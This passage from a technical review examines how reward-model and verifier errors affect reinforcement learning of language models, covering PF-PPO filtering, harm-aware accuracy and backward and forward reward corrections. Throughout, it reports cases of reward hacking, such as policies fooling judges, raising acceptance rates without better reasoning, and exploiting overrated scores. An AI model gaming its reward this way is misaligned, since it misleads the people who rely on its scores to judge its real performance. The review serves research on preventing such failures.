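where $\Delta$ is the largest error and $B$ is the size of the largest feature vector. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\Delta = B = 1$, the limit is about 5 in a million for $T = 1$ and 2 in ten billion for $T = 2$. A rare error that is harmless in a short run may thus matter in a long one, which fits the late collapses under real reward models.

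The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one, which leads to reward hacking. Shang and colleagues add a less obvious error, which is giving a bad response a middling score. The policy can then keep producing that response for a long time, even though a better one would earn more. Because of the same effect, an error can also help.

### How a mediocre response traps the policy

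In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best response to a prompt has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and a bad one has −1. The example below uses these rewards with invented starting probabilities.

| Response | True reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1% | +1.10 | +0.011 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 49% | +0.90 | +0.440 |
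| Bad | −1 | 50% | −0.90 | −0.451 |

The best response has the largest advantage, but the mediocre response's logit grows 40 times faster because the policy generates it 49 times as often. As the mediocre response becomes more likely, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the best response's advantage shrinks to 0.2. The best response's probability falls to about 0.03%, so with eight samples per prompt, the policy would generate it about once every 400 times the prompt came up.

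The policy eventually escapes if it follows the exact gradient, because the best response is still slightly better than average. But if a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response has a positive advantage, and the policy moves straight towards it. Because the error removes the trap, the policy in this example becomes 90% likely to write the best response several hundred times sooner than under the true reward.

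Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be made arbitrarily long by making the best response rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes the responses share no features. When the mediocre and best responses are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other, and the trap may disappear. A solution with one slip in the last line shares nearly all its steps with the correct solution, so giving it a fairly high score may do little harm. A shortcut that sometimes gives the right answer is a more likely trap.

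They found a similar effect when they trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier for the untrained model, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the untrained model's probability of meeting each constraint doesn't fully determine which reward works better. Rewarding a program for the share of unit tests it passes is also a form of partial credit.

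### Predicting the best of 13 reward models

If some misrankings are harmless, a measure that leaves them out should predict training results better. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a misranking as an error if the worse response scores below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to make the policy produce that response more often.

They tested this measure by training four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, under each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. As before, the prompts came from UltraFeedback and ArmoRM supplied the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and using it to choose a reward model usually lost less of the possible gain. Giving more weight to pairs of probable responses didn't consistently help.

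Even the improved measures had rank correlations below 0.4 with the outcome, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 could easily arise by chance. Therefore, neither kind of accuracy was very useful for choosing a reward model in this test.

Harm-aware accuracy might do worse on reasoning tasks. Suppose the average score is 0.5, and a reward model gives a correct solution 0.2 and a wrong one 0.3. The measure doesn't count this mistake because the policy will move away from the wrong solution. But the policy will also move away from the correct one, which on a hard problem may be the only correct solution in the batch.

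Both this test and the Pythia experiment provide little direct evidence about multi-step reasoning. They used general chat prompts, and ArmoRM would be a poor judge of solutions, given its low accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs. Treating a model's scores as ground truth is also risky because a policy may learn to fool the model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained under judges that reasoned before scoring kept improving according to a larger "gold-standard" judge, while judges that didn't reason led to severe reward hacking. However, *Checking the Checkers* reports that the successful policies had fooled the gold-standard judge as well.

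### Why a small average error can cause a large loss

More fundamentally, accuracy can fail as a predictor because it is an average over the responses in a test set, and training changes which responses the policy writes. Low test error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, the gap between the trained policy's true reward and the best possible.

Suppose half of a policy's responses are correct. The reward model scores correct responses 1 and wrong ones 0, except for the one response in 1,000 that is wrong but contains a pattern the reward model scores 2. The average error is 0.002, and the reward model correctly ranks 99.8% of pairs with one correct and one wrong response. With no KL penalty, the optimal policy under this reward writes only wrong responses that contain the pattern, so its accuracy is 0.

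The optimal policy is still correct only 2% of the time with a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, but it is correct 87% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, compared with 88% under the true reward. The stronger penalty helps here because it keeps the policy close to the responses that the reward model scored accurately. A test can guarantee low regret only if it also limits the reward model's error on every response that training might make more likely.

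*No Free Checker* (Yu et al., 2026) describes the same problem in robotics. A verifier can agree with people on ordinary attempts at a task but fail on the attempts that training produces, because training moves the policy towards attempts that the verifier misjudges.

*Checking the Checkers* summarises an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a language model on medical questions using judges that checked each response against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training, while there was no such rise with a strong judge.

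### Comparisons on reasoning tasks

Accuracy does predict large differences in how well policies perform after training with judges that compare an answer with a reference. *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. These figures don't cover judges with accuracies between 81% and 92%.

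Qwen2.5-7B tolerated a much higher rate of random errors, but a judge's mistakes follow patterns and can become more common as the policy changes. So a threshold measured with one set of judges may not hold for others.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found that two judges with almost equal agreement scores had opposite effects on the policies trained under them. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical, legal and financial questions, using up to 12 language models as judges. They scored each judge by how well its verdicts on individual criteria agreed with those of three stronger reference models, which also graded the trained policies. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 score of about 0.76. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma as judge was among the best, but the one trained with Qwen3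 8B, which was judging responses from a copy of itself, ended up worse than before training.

Low agreement was still informative, since LFM2 24B had the lowest F1 of the judges compared on these questions, 0.54, and the policies trained with it were weak. The 8-billion-parameter policy still improved on its starting score, while the 1.7-billion-parameter policy fell well below its own. This difference is consistent with the theory of reward variance.

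Plesner and colleagues point out one reason why agreement is an imperfect guide. F1 counts every criterion equally, but the reward weights some criteria more heavily, and GRPO uses only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. If a judge wrongly credits all of those responses with meeting the same criterion, its F1 falls, but the same responses still have the higher rewards. Fewer mistakes can do more damage if they are on criteria that separate good responses from bad ones.

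A much more accurate reward model can also produce a policy that is only slightly better. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide whether a response's final answer matches the reference. On their test set, its 7-billion-parameter version was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker. They then trained two policies with GRPO under each checker. The table shows the policies' average accuracy on seven benchmarks, graded by hand.

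| Policy | Before training | Trained with Math-Verify | Trained with xVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6% | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 57.2% | 60.4% | 61.2% |

xVerify added only 0.8 points for each policy. Part of the explanation is that the overall accuracy figures exaggerate the difference on mathematics. Math-Verify can't handle many multiple-choice and classification answers, but on mathematical answers it was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 96.4% for xVerify.

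The policy can also learn to avoid the weaker checker's mistakes. Chen and colleagues observed that policies trained with Math-Verify consistently put their answers in the box that it checks. They call this reward hacking, but it is harmless if the boxed answer is right. Once every answer is boxed, most of the false negatives should disappear, much as they did when Egashira and colleagues' policies stopped using a forbidden marker. Policies trained with xVerify reached high accuracy in fewer steps, as one would expect if Math-Verify's errors mainly delayed learning.

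A better verifier should help more when the policy can't avoid the errors by changing its format. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tests verifiers on answers whose equivalence is hard to establish. On 168 cases chosen because Math-Verify disagreed with a stronger judge, Math-Verify was right only 6% of the time, while the language model GPT-OSS-120B was right 95% of the time. The cases were selected for disagreement, so the 6% doesn't measure Math-Verify's usual accuracy. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base under three verifiers on two datasets, GPT-OSS-120B made the most difference on the dataset with the harder-to-check answers.

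A stronger judge may also prevent damage without teaching the policy anything new. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared small policies trained under judges of different strengths. It measured their accuracy on 200 held-out problems, with each policy always choosing its most likely next token. No judge detectably raised this accuracy. It stayed flat under the strongest judge, while one policy's accuracy fell to 9% under one weak judge and 2% under another by step 150. Judges still accepted more of the answers, with one judge's acceptance rate rising from 57% to 91%.

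When two policies were trained with the judge whose acceptance rate reached 91%, their accuracy on randomly sampled responses rose by 13 and 23 points within 50 steps, but accuracy on their most likely responses hardly changed. The policies had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers that were already most likely. Measuring only sampled responses would have made it look as if training with this judge had greatly improved their reasoning.

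## A test of discarding responses with unreliable scores

PF-PPO, the policy filtration method of Zhang and colleagues, changes which responses the policy learns from without correcting the reward model's errors. It scores several responses to each prompt, keeps some based on their rank, and runs ordinary PPO on those. This can reduce the effect of errors only if the discarded scores are less reliable than the ones it keeps.

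### Reliability at high, low and middling scores

To find out where scores are reliable, Zhang and colleagues had a fine-tuned policy write 10 responses to each of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval. They grouped responses with similar scores, calculated the share of correct programs in each group, and repeated the process ten times. The share stayed about the same each time in groups with high or low scores but varied in groups with middling scores. The researchers found the same pattern on MBPP, LeetCode problems, and two sets of elementary-school mathematics problems in Chinese, Ape210K and CMATH.

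Their explanation is that some responses are easy to judge because they match a known solution or contain an obvious error. Others, such as programs that take a novel approach, are hard to judge and may get a middling score.

Part of the pattern would appear even with a perfectly calibrated reward model. In a group of 100 responses, chance alone moves the average by about 5 points from one repetition to the next if half are correct, but by only about 2 if 95% are correct. A middling score is weaker evidence of whether a particular response is correct, but the varying averages don't show that the reward model makes more mistakes at middling scores.

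High scores aren't always right either. The faulty fraction-to-decimal program had one, so a filter that favours high scores would tend to keep it.

### Three ways to keep responses

PF-PPO samples $N$ responses to a prompt, ranks them by score, and selects responses at random with a fixed probability for each rank. The table gives these probabilities for $N = 5$, the number used in the code experiments.

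| Filter | 1st (highest score) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th (lowest score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-random | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Best-worst | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Best-random and best-worst use about two of every five responses to update the policy and critic, but the reward model still has to score all five.

### Choosing a filter before training

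Zhang and colleagues wanted to predict which filter would work without training a policy under each one. They applied each filter to responses from an existing policy, grouped the remaining responses by score, and fitted a straight line that predicts a group's average correctness from its average score. The measure is the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_g (c_g - \ell_g)^2}{\sum_g (c_g - m)^2}$$

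where $c_g$ is the average correctness of group $g$, $\ell_g$ is the line's prediction for it and $m$ is the mean over all groups. A value of 1 means that the scores predict the group averages perfectly.

Because $R^2$ uses group averages, it doesn't show errors on individual responses. If exactly half of the responses that score 0.5 are correct, the group can fall on the line even though the score doesn't distinguish the correct responses from the incorrect ones.

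$R^2$ also depends on how widely the remaining scores are spread. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and average correctness equals the score plus a random deviation whose standard deviation is 0.1 at every score. $R^2$ is then the variance of the kept scores divided by the sum of that variance and 0.01. In this example, the best response comes from the top fifth of scores and the worst from the bottom fifth. The table compares the example with the values Zhang and colleagues measured.

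| Responses kept | Measured $R^2$ | $R^2$ with equal noise at every score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 0.89 |
| Best-of-N | 0.454 | 0.25 |
| Best-random | 0.922 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst | 0.952 | 0.94 |

The example reproduces the order of the four values even though its middling and extreme scores are equally reliable. Best-worst gets a high $R^2$ because it keeps the two ends of the range, and best-of-N gets a low one because it keeps a narrow band. The measured values are therefore weak evidence that filtering removes unreliable scores.

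A second table in the paper compares 11 training strategies. Besides the three filters and unfiltered PPO, it includes filters that use a score threshold and others that give a response more weight the further its score is from zero. Across all 11, the correlation between $R^2$ and HumanEval accuracy is about 0.80. But much of that correlation comes from best-of-N, which is far below the rest on both measures. Among the seven filters that keep some responses besides the highest-scoring ones, the correlation is −0.54.

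That negative figure depends on which of two inconsistent values is used for best-random. The second table gives its $R^2$ as 0.841, while the first gives 0.922 for what should be the same measurement. With 0.922, the correlation among the seven filters is about zero. With 0.841, best-random has a lower $R^2$ than PPO with all five responses, so a researcher who chose by $R^2$ would have rejected the strategy that got the highest HumanEval score. $R^2$ seems useful for ruling out a very bad filter but not for picking the best of several reasonable ones.

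### Results on code and mathematics

For code, Zhang and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They tested it on HumanEval, MBPP and a harder benchmark they built from 160 LeetCode contest problems with 100 test cases each. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. BOND, included for comparison, uses supervised learning to train a policy to imitate its own best-of-N responses.

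| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| BOND | 80.8 | 75.2 | 30.0 |
| PPO, one response per prompt | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO, all five responses | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-of-N | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

The fair comparison for a filter is PPO with all five responses. On LeetCode, best-random scores 7.8 points higher than ordinary PPO, but 4.6 of those points come from sampling several responses to the same prompt and only 3.2 come from filtering them. Those 3.2 points amount to about five of the 160 problems, and best-worst's advantage over PPO with all five responses is about one problem. The 10.0% gain in the paper's abstract is a relative improvement over BOND.

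Each score is also the best of five checkpoints on the benchmark itself, which favours unstable runs.

The training curves are better evidence that filtering reduces the effect of reward errors. On HumanEval, PF-PPO reached about the same reward model score as PPO with all five responses but solved clearly more problems, so its policy probably gained less of that score from the reward model's mistakes.

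Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics with three kinds of reward: a learned reward model, an exact check of the final answer, and a combination of the two. They compared best-random filtering with PPO on one response per prompt.

| Reward | Ape210K, PPO | Ape210K, filtered | CMATH, PPO | CMATH, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 84.1 | 86.2 | 92.3 | 95.1 |
| Exact check | 82.1 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
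| Combined | 83.9 | 84.3 | 93.1 | 94.2 |

Filtering improved all six results, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of sampling several responses, which accounted for more than half of the LeetCode gain.

In a larger test, the researchers trained one of ByteDance's Doubao models on many kinds of task at once. PF-PPO scored higher than ordinary PPO by 2.3 points in logic, 1.1 in mathematics, 1.0 on complex tasks, and 1.6 to 1.9 on instruction following, knowledge and language understanding. It made almost no difference on code (−0.2) or on science and engineering (−0.1), which together made up almost half of the test questions.

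Zhang and colleagues treat changes of more than 0.5 points as significant. That threshold is too low for the smaller test sets. A score of 63.8% on the 680 language questions, for example, has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The lack of a gain on code, measured on 3,933 problems, is more certain than several of the gains. It is also surprising, because filtering had looked most useful for code.

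### Why keeping only the best responses fails

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results of best-of-N to a lack of bad examples. In supervised learning, a model can learn just by imitating good responses, but in reinforcement learning it also needs bad ones to learn what to avoid.

A small calculation shows how this happens in PPO. Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the rewards are exactly right, and a filter produces a training set in which a share $q$ of the responses is correct. PF-PPO trains the critic on the filtered responses too, so the critic learns to expect a reward of $q$. Correct responses then have an advantage of $1-q$ and wrong ones an advantage of $-q$. The average push on the log-odds of a correct response is

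$$q(1-q)(1-p) + (1-q)(-q)(-p) = q(1-q)$$

The table gives this value for five responses per prompt.

| Responses kept | Policy 20% correct | Policy 50% correct | Policy 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| Best-of-N | 0.220 | 0.030 | 0.0003 |
| Best-random | 0.235 | 0.219 | 0.109 |
| Best-worst | 0.223 | 0.250 | 0.223 |

With best-of-N, learning nearly stops once the policy can usually solve a problem at least once in five attempts. The selected responses succeed, as the critic predicts, and the update excludes the failed attempts. But the benchmarks allow only one attempt, so the policy can still fail often on them.

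Much of the problem in this example comes from the critic. If it were trained on all five responses, it would predict a reward of $p$, and the push at 80% correct would rise from 0.0003 to 0.040.

This explanation fits HumanEval better than LeetCode, because the policy started at 74.2% on HumanEval but 15.2% on LeetCode. The policy may have found the LeetCode training problems easier than the test problems, because the researchers had already fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions to problems from that training collection. Reward errors could also be partly responsible, because when all five programs are wrong, best-of-N keeps the one the reward model overrates most.

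### Gains without a noisy reward model

Filtering raised accuracy on Ape210K from 82.1% to 83.8% even when responses were scored by exact answer checks instead of a learned reward model. This gain is hard to explain if filtering works only by removing unreliable scores, since there were no learned scores or middling scores to remove. The check may occasionally have marked a correct answer wrong, but ranking responses by its results wouldn't fix that.

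The calculation with exact rewards offers another explanation. On problems the policy solves 20% of the time, best-random raises the average push per response from 0.160 to 0.235, because it puts more of the rare correct solutions into the training set. It lowers the push on problems the policy solves 80% of the time. Filtering therefore moves training towards hard problems, with or without reward errors.

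If filtering also removed noise, it should help most with the noisiest reward. On CMATH, it added 2.8 points with the learned reward, 1.1 with the combination and 0.4 with the exact check, which is the expected order. On Ape210K, the gains were 2.1, 0.4 and 1.7, so filtering helped far more with the exact check than with the noisier combination. Two benchmarks with one result per setting are too little evidence to tell whether filtering also removed noise.

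The exact check also produced a worse policy than the learned reward on both benchmarks, with and without filtering. One possible reason is reward variance. Razin and colleagues link it to faster learning, and learned scores vary even when the responses to a prompt are all right or all wrong. The exact check makes fewer errors than the learned reward, so this result weakens the assumption that a better policy must be due to fewer errors in the training set.

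The same kind of update explains why Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, arrived at a filter much like best-worst without considering noise. They wanted to save computation by generating many responses and training on only a few. They prove that the subset with the greatest reward variance consists of some of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. If rewards are binary, an equal number of each maximizes the variance.

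Tests of the maximum-variance filter used GRPO with rule-based rewards on mathematics and chemistry, with Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Training with the filter reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. On grade-school mathematics, the filter also beat a random selection of the same size, so the benefit didn't come only from reducing the computation per update. Keeping only the highest-scoring responses did worse, as it had in PF-PPO.

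Two later papers give similar reasons for selecting responses. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, with binary rewards, the size of GRPO's gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. High variance therefore allows a large update but doesn't guarantee one. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) discards responses that carry little information or have the same advantage as another response in their group. The aim in both is a stronger or less repetitive signal rather than more accurate rewards.

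### Treating selected responses as ordinary samples

PPO assumes that responses appear in training as often as the current policy generates them. A filter breaks this assumption. With five responses, best-random selects the top one with probability 1/2 instead of 1/5, so top responses are 2.5 times as common in training as PPO assumes, and each of the others is 0.625 times as common.

PPO's probability ratio doesn't correct for this, because it compares the updated policy with the policy that wrote the response and doesn't account for the filter. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) analyses a related case, in which training omits the correction for responses from an older policy. Omitting it can reduce variance but generally biases the gradient.

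PF-PPO's bias can't be separated from its benefit. Under best-random, weighting top responses by 0.4 and the others by 1.6 would restore the natural proportions, but it would also undo the filter's average effect. Under best-worst, no weighting could restore them, because the second-, third- and fourth-ranked responses are always discarded. Zhang and colleagues report that PF-PPO reached a reward as high as PPO's despite the approximation.

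A filter can do serious harm when the policy is able to change how often its responses pass. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, studied a common filter that discards responses cut off by the length limit. If $C$ is the event that a response finishes and the critic learns only from finished responses, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid C])\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \mid C\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$$

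where $R$ is the reward. The policy learns to do well when it finishes and has no direct incentive to finish. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems this way, the reward for finished responses rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%.

PF-PPO is less exposed to this failure because every prompt contributes at least one response. But best-of-N has a similar flaw, since it doesn't train the policy to improve the four responses it discards. *EasyPPO* addresses the failure by filtering only the policy's updates and training the critic on all the responses. This made training more stable, though not completely stable. It would be easy to try in PF-PPO, because the reward model has already scored all the responses.

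### An independent comparison

*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared both PF-PPO filters with unfiltered training. It used GRPO instead of PPO and trained two Qwen3 models on competition mathematics, scored by an exact answer check, and on dialogue, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks and, for dialogue, a score from 0 to 1 from a separate language model judge.

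| Responses used | Mathematics, 1.7B | Mathematics, 4B | Dialogue, 1.7B | Dialogue, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39.81 | 54.78 | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Best-random | 38.28 | 54.42 | 0.856 | 0.877 |
| Best-worst | 38.78 | 53.03 | 0.840 | 0.866 |

Best-random improved training with the learned reward and hurt it with the exact one, as the noise explanation predicts. On dialogue, the judge preferred the responses of the smaller model trained with best-random to those of the one trained on all responses, even though the best-random model's ArmoRM score was slightly lower (0.0832 against 0.0839). This resembles the HumanEval curves, where filtering improved true performance without raising the learned reward.

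The support is limited because the learned reward and the exact reward were used on different tasks. Results from dialogue are also weak evidence about errors in multi-step reasoning. The mathematics result contradicts the gain Zhang and colleagues reported with exact checks, perhaps because they gave PF-PPO five responses per prompt and ordinary PPO only one.

The researchers then corrupted 5% of the rewards for the smaller model. On mathematics, they flipped right and wrong verdicts at random. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points to 36.98 without filtering, by 1.1 points to 37.15 with best-random, and by 3.7 points to 35.09 with best-worst. This left best-random 0.17 points ahead of unfiltered training. On dialogue, they moved corrupted scores to the opposite extreme of the group, and both filters ended with lower ArmoRM scores than unfiltered training.

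These artificial errors differ from the ones PF-PPO is designed to avoid because they are at the ends of the score range. A flipped verdict is always a 0 or a 1, and a corrupted dialogue score always ties for the highest or lowest in its group. Best-worst therefore tends to select the corrupted responses, and its results show how much the method depends on extreme scores being correct.

GEOALIGN looks for unreliable responses without relying on the size of their scores. It represents each response by the policy's internal activations and calculates the direction from lower-scoring to higher-scoring responses. It then replaces responses whose direction differs strongly from the rest of the batch. The artificially corrupted responses were concentrated among these outliers, so the method detects some reward errors. It raised the smaller model's accuracy on mathematics from 39.81 to 40.44 with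 clean rewards and from 36.98 to 38.20 with corrupted ones. But the gain with clean rewards depended on one setting of the detection threshold, and four other settings gave between 39.53 and 39.93.

Anyone repeating the PF-PPO experiments should be careful with the version in verl, an open-source training library. Its best-random option gives the top response a weight of 0.4 and all others 0.1, which matches the paper's probabilities for five responses to one prompt. However, the function picks the top score from the whole batch it receives, rather than among each prompt's responses. In a batch of 1,000 responses to many prompts, the best-worst option would fill practically all 1,000 places with copies of two responses if no scores tie. The default option weights each response by its squared score, so if wrong answers score 0 and correct ones 1, it discards essentially every wrong answer,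 much as best-of-N does.

### Errors among the highest scores

Even if middling scores are the least reliable, they may not be the ones that matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analysed how errors at different scores affect the optimal policy under a KL penalty. They assume that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the reward model reorders them without changing their overall distribution. The trained policy's expected true reward is then

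$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,t(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

where $t(u)$ is the true reward of a response that the reward model scores $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight of that score. The weight grows exponentially with the score. With $\beta = 0.1$, responses that score above 0.9 carry 63% of the total weight, while those between 0.4 and 0.6 carry less than 2%.

The analysis leaves out how the policy changes during training, so discarding middling scores could still make learning steadier or faster. It also assumes that equally good responses get equal scores, so it doesn't cover reward models that score tidy wrong solutions above untidy wrong ones. But it suggests that PF-PPO discards the scores that least affect the policy a long training run produces.

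Middling scores also have little influence on individual updates. If five responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the critic expects 0.5, their advantages are 0.4, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.4. The middle three account for only 6% of the total squared advantage. If the response that scored 0.5 is correct, it should have received a positive advantage, and discarding it doesn't fix that error.

The most damaging error in a group like this would be a wrong solution with a score of 0.9. Best-random and best-worst would both make it 2.5 times as common in the training data. Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that such errors were fairly rare in their experiments, even at the end of ordinary, unfiltered RLHF training, where $R^2$ was still 0.876. In runs where the policy has learned to exploit its reward model, the highest scores are the most likely to be wrong, and selecting by rank would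 speed up the exploitation.

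## Tests of correcting, checking or strengthening the reward

Policy filtration leaves the scores unchanged and only restricts which responses the policy learns from. Other remedies change the rewards, use a better scorer, or limit how far the policy can move while optimizing a flawed score.

### The backward correction

Suppose errors depend only on whether a response is correct. The observed reward $\tilde r$ then averages $\mathrm{FPR} + J r^*$, so anyone who knows the two error rates can recover the true reward on average:

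$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid r^*] = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} + J r^* - \mathrm{FPR}}{J} = r^*$$

El Mansouri and colleagues adapted this backward correction from supervised learning with mislabelled data. Their 8-billion-parameter outcome reward model accepts 21.6% of wrong solutions and rejects 32.4% of correct ones, so $J$ is 0.46. After correction, an accepted solution receives a reward of $(1 - 0.216)/0.46 = 1.70$ and a rejected one receives −0.47. On average, correct solutions then receive the intended reward of 1 and wrong ones the intended 0.

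Individual rewards become more extreme as $J$ shrinks. The table assumes equal false positive and false negative rates and a policy that is correct half the time. The last column shows roughly how many responses an update needs, relative to clean rewards, for the same precision.

| Each error rate | $J$ | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 times as many |
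| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 6.3 times as many |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 100 times as many |

Uncorrected rewards would require just as many responses, because dividing by $J$ enlarges the signal and the noise equally. The correction restores the average size of the update but adds no information about which responses are correct.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the theoretical prediction that sampling more responses makes up for random errors. It added false positives and false negatives to GRPO training on grade-school mathematics, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The errors reduced accuracy, and the loss persisted even with many more responses per prompt.

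### Gains from the backward correction

GRPO cancels the correction because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards removes any rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues derived a separate, variance-adjusted correction for GRPO, but they mostly used Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this division and that they regard as the corrected version of GRPO. They trained five policies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics and flipped rewards at several rates. Without correction, the flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, with the largest loss at a $J$ of 0.1. The correction raised accuracy in all 16 comparisons, by 0.5 to 15.5 points.

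They also tested it with real reward models, after converting the scores to 0 or 1.

| Policy | Reward model | Task | Uncorrected (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 9.0 | 10.5 |
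| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 8.6 | 8.7 |

It's not clear that these gains come from removing errors. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the false positive rate cancels and the corrected advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\tilde r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\tilde r)}{J}$$

El Mansouri and colleagues used the same pair of error rates for all prompts, so the correction multiplies the reward's part of every update by the same number. Raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty would together have the same effect. The paper doesn't include a run that changes those two settings and leaves the rewards uncorrected. Such a run would show whether knowing the error rates matters.

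When rewards were randomly flipped, three of the corrected runs of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model also beat the same model's run on clean rewards, by about 3 to 5 points. Removing errors alone could at best match clean rewards, so something else must have helped. The researchers suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularization.

One comparison suggests how much results vary between runs. In ordinary GRPO, correcting the rewards and then dividing them by their own standard deviation should change nothing, as the paper explains. But with the 8-billion-parameter outcome model, accuracy was 72.8% with this correction and 76.5% without any. The full correction for GRPO, which divides by an estimate of the true reward's standard deviation, reached 79.1%. Its gain over no correction is smaller than the 3.7-point difference between the two methods that should be equivalent.

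The correction also needs labelled data. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems, about 1,500 for GSM8K, to estimate the error rates. Those known answers might be more useful as rewards, since Cheng and colleagues kept a process reward model stable by checking answers on only a tenth of the problems.

### The forward correction

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the backward correction and a forward correction that needs only the false negative rate. The forward correction reweights each response's gradient so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with clean rewards.

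Weighting accepted responses by FNR and rejected ones by FNR − 1 has this property. With the outcome model's rates, these weights are 0.324 and −0.676. Correct solutions then have an average weight of $0.676 \times 0.324 - 0.324 \times 0.676 = 0$, and wrong solutions have an average weight of −0.46, which is $-J$. The update makes correct solutions more likely by making wrong ones less likely. The weights stay between −1 and 1 however small $J$ is, which fits Cai and colleagues' finding that the forward correction is more stable under heavy noise.

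*Checking the Checkers* uses a small language model to recheck about 10% of the answers that the rule rejected and so estimate the false negative rate during training. When the rule rejected correct answers because of their format, training with this correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gain over the rule's rewards was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Errors that depend on the question

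Both corrections rely on average error rates, which can hide errors that reverse the update on some questions. Suppose half the questions have a wrong reference answer, and 40% of the policy's wrong responses to those questions match it. On these questions, no correct response is rewarded but 40% of wrong ones are, so $J$ is −0.4. On the other questions, $J$ is 1. If the policy is equally accurate on both halves, the overall rates are 50% false negatives and 20% false positives, which give a $J$ of 0.3.

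The backward correction then multiplies every advantage by 3.3, which makes the wrong updates on badly labelled questions 3.3 times larger. Those questions need a negative multiplier, but anyone who knew which questions they were could fix the reference answers instead.

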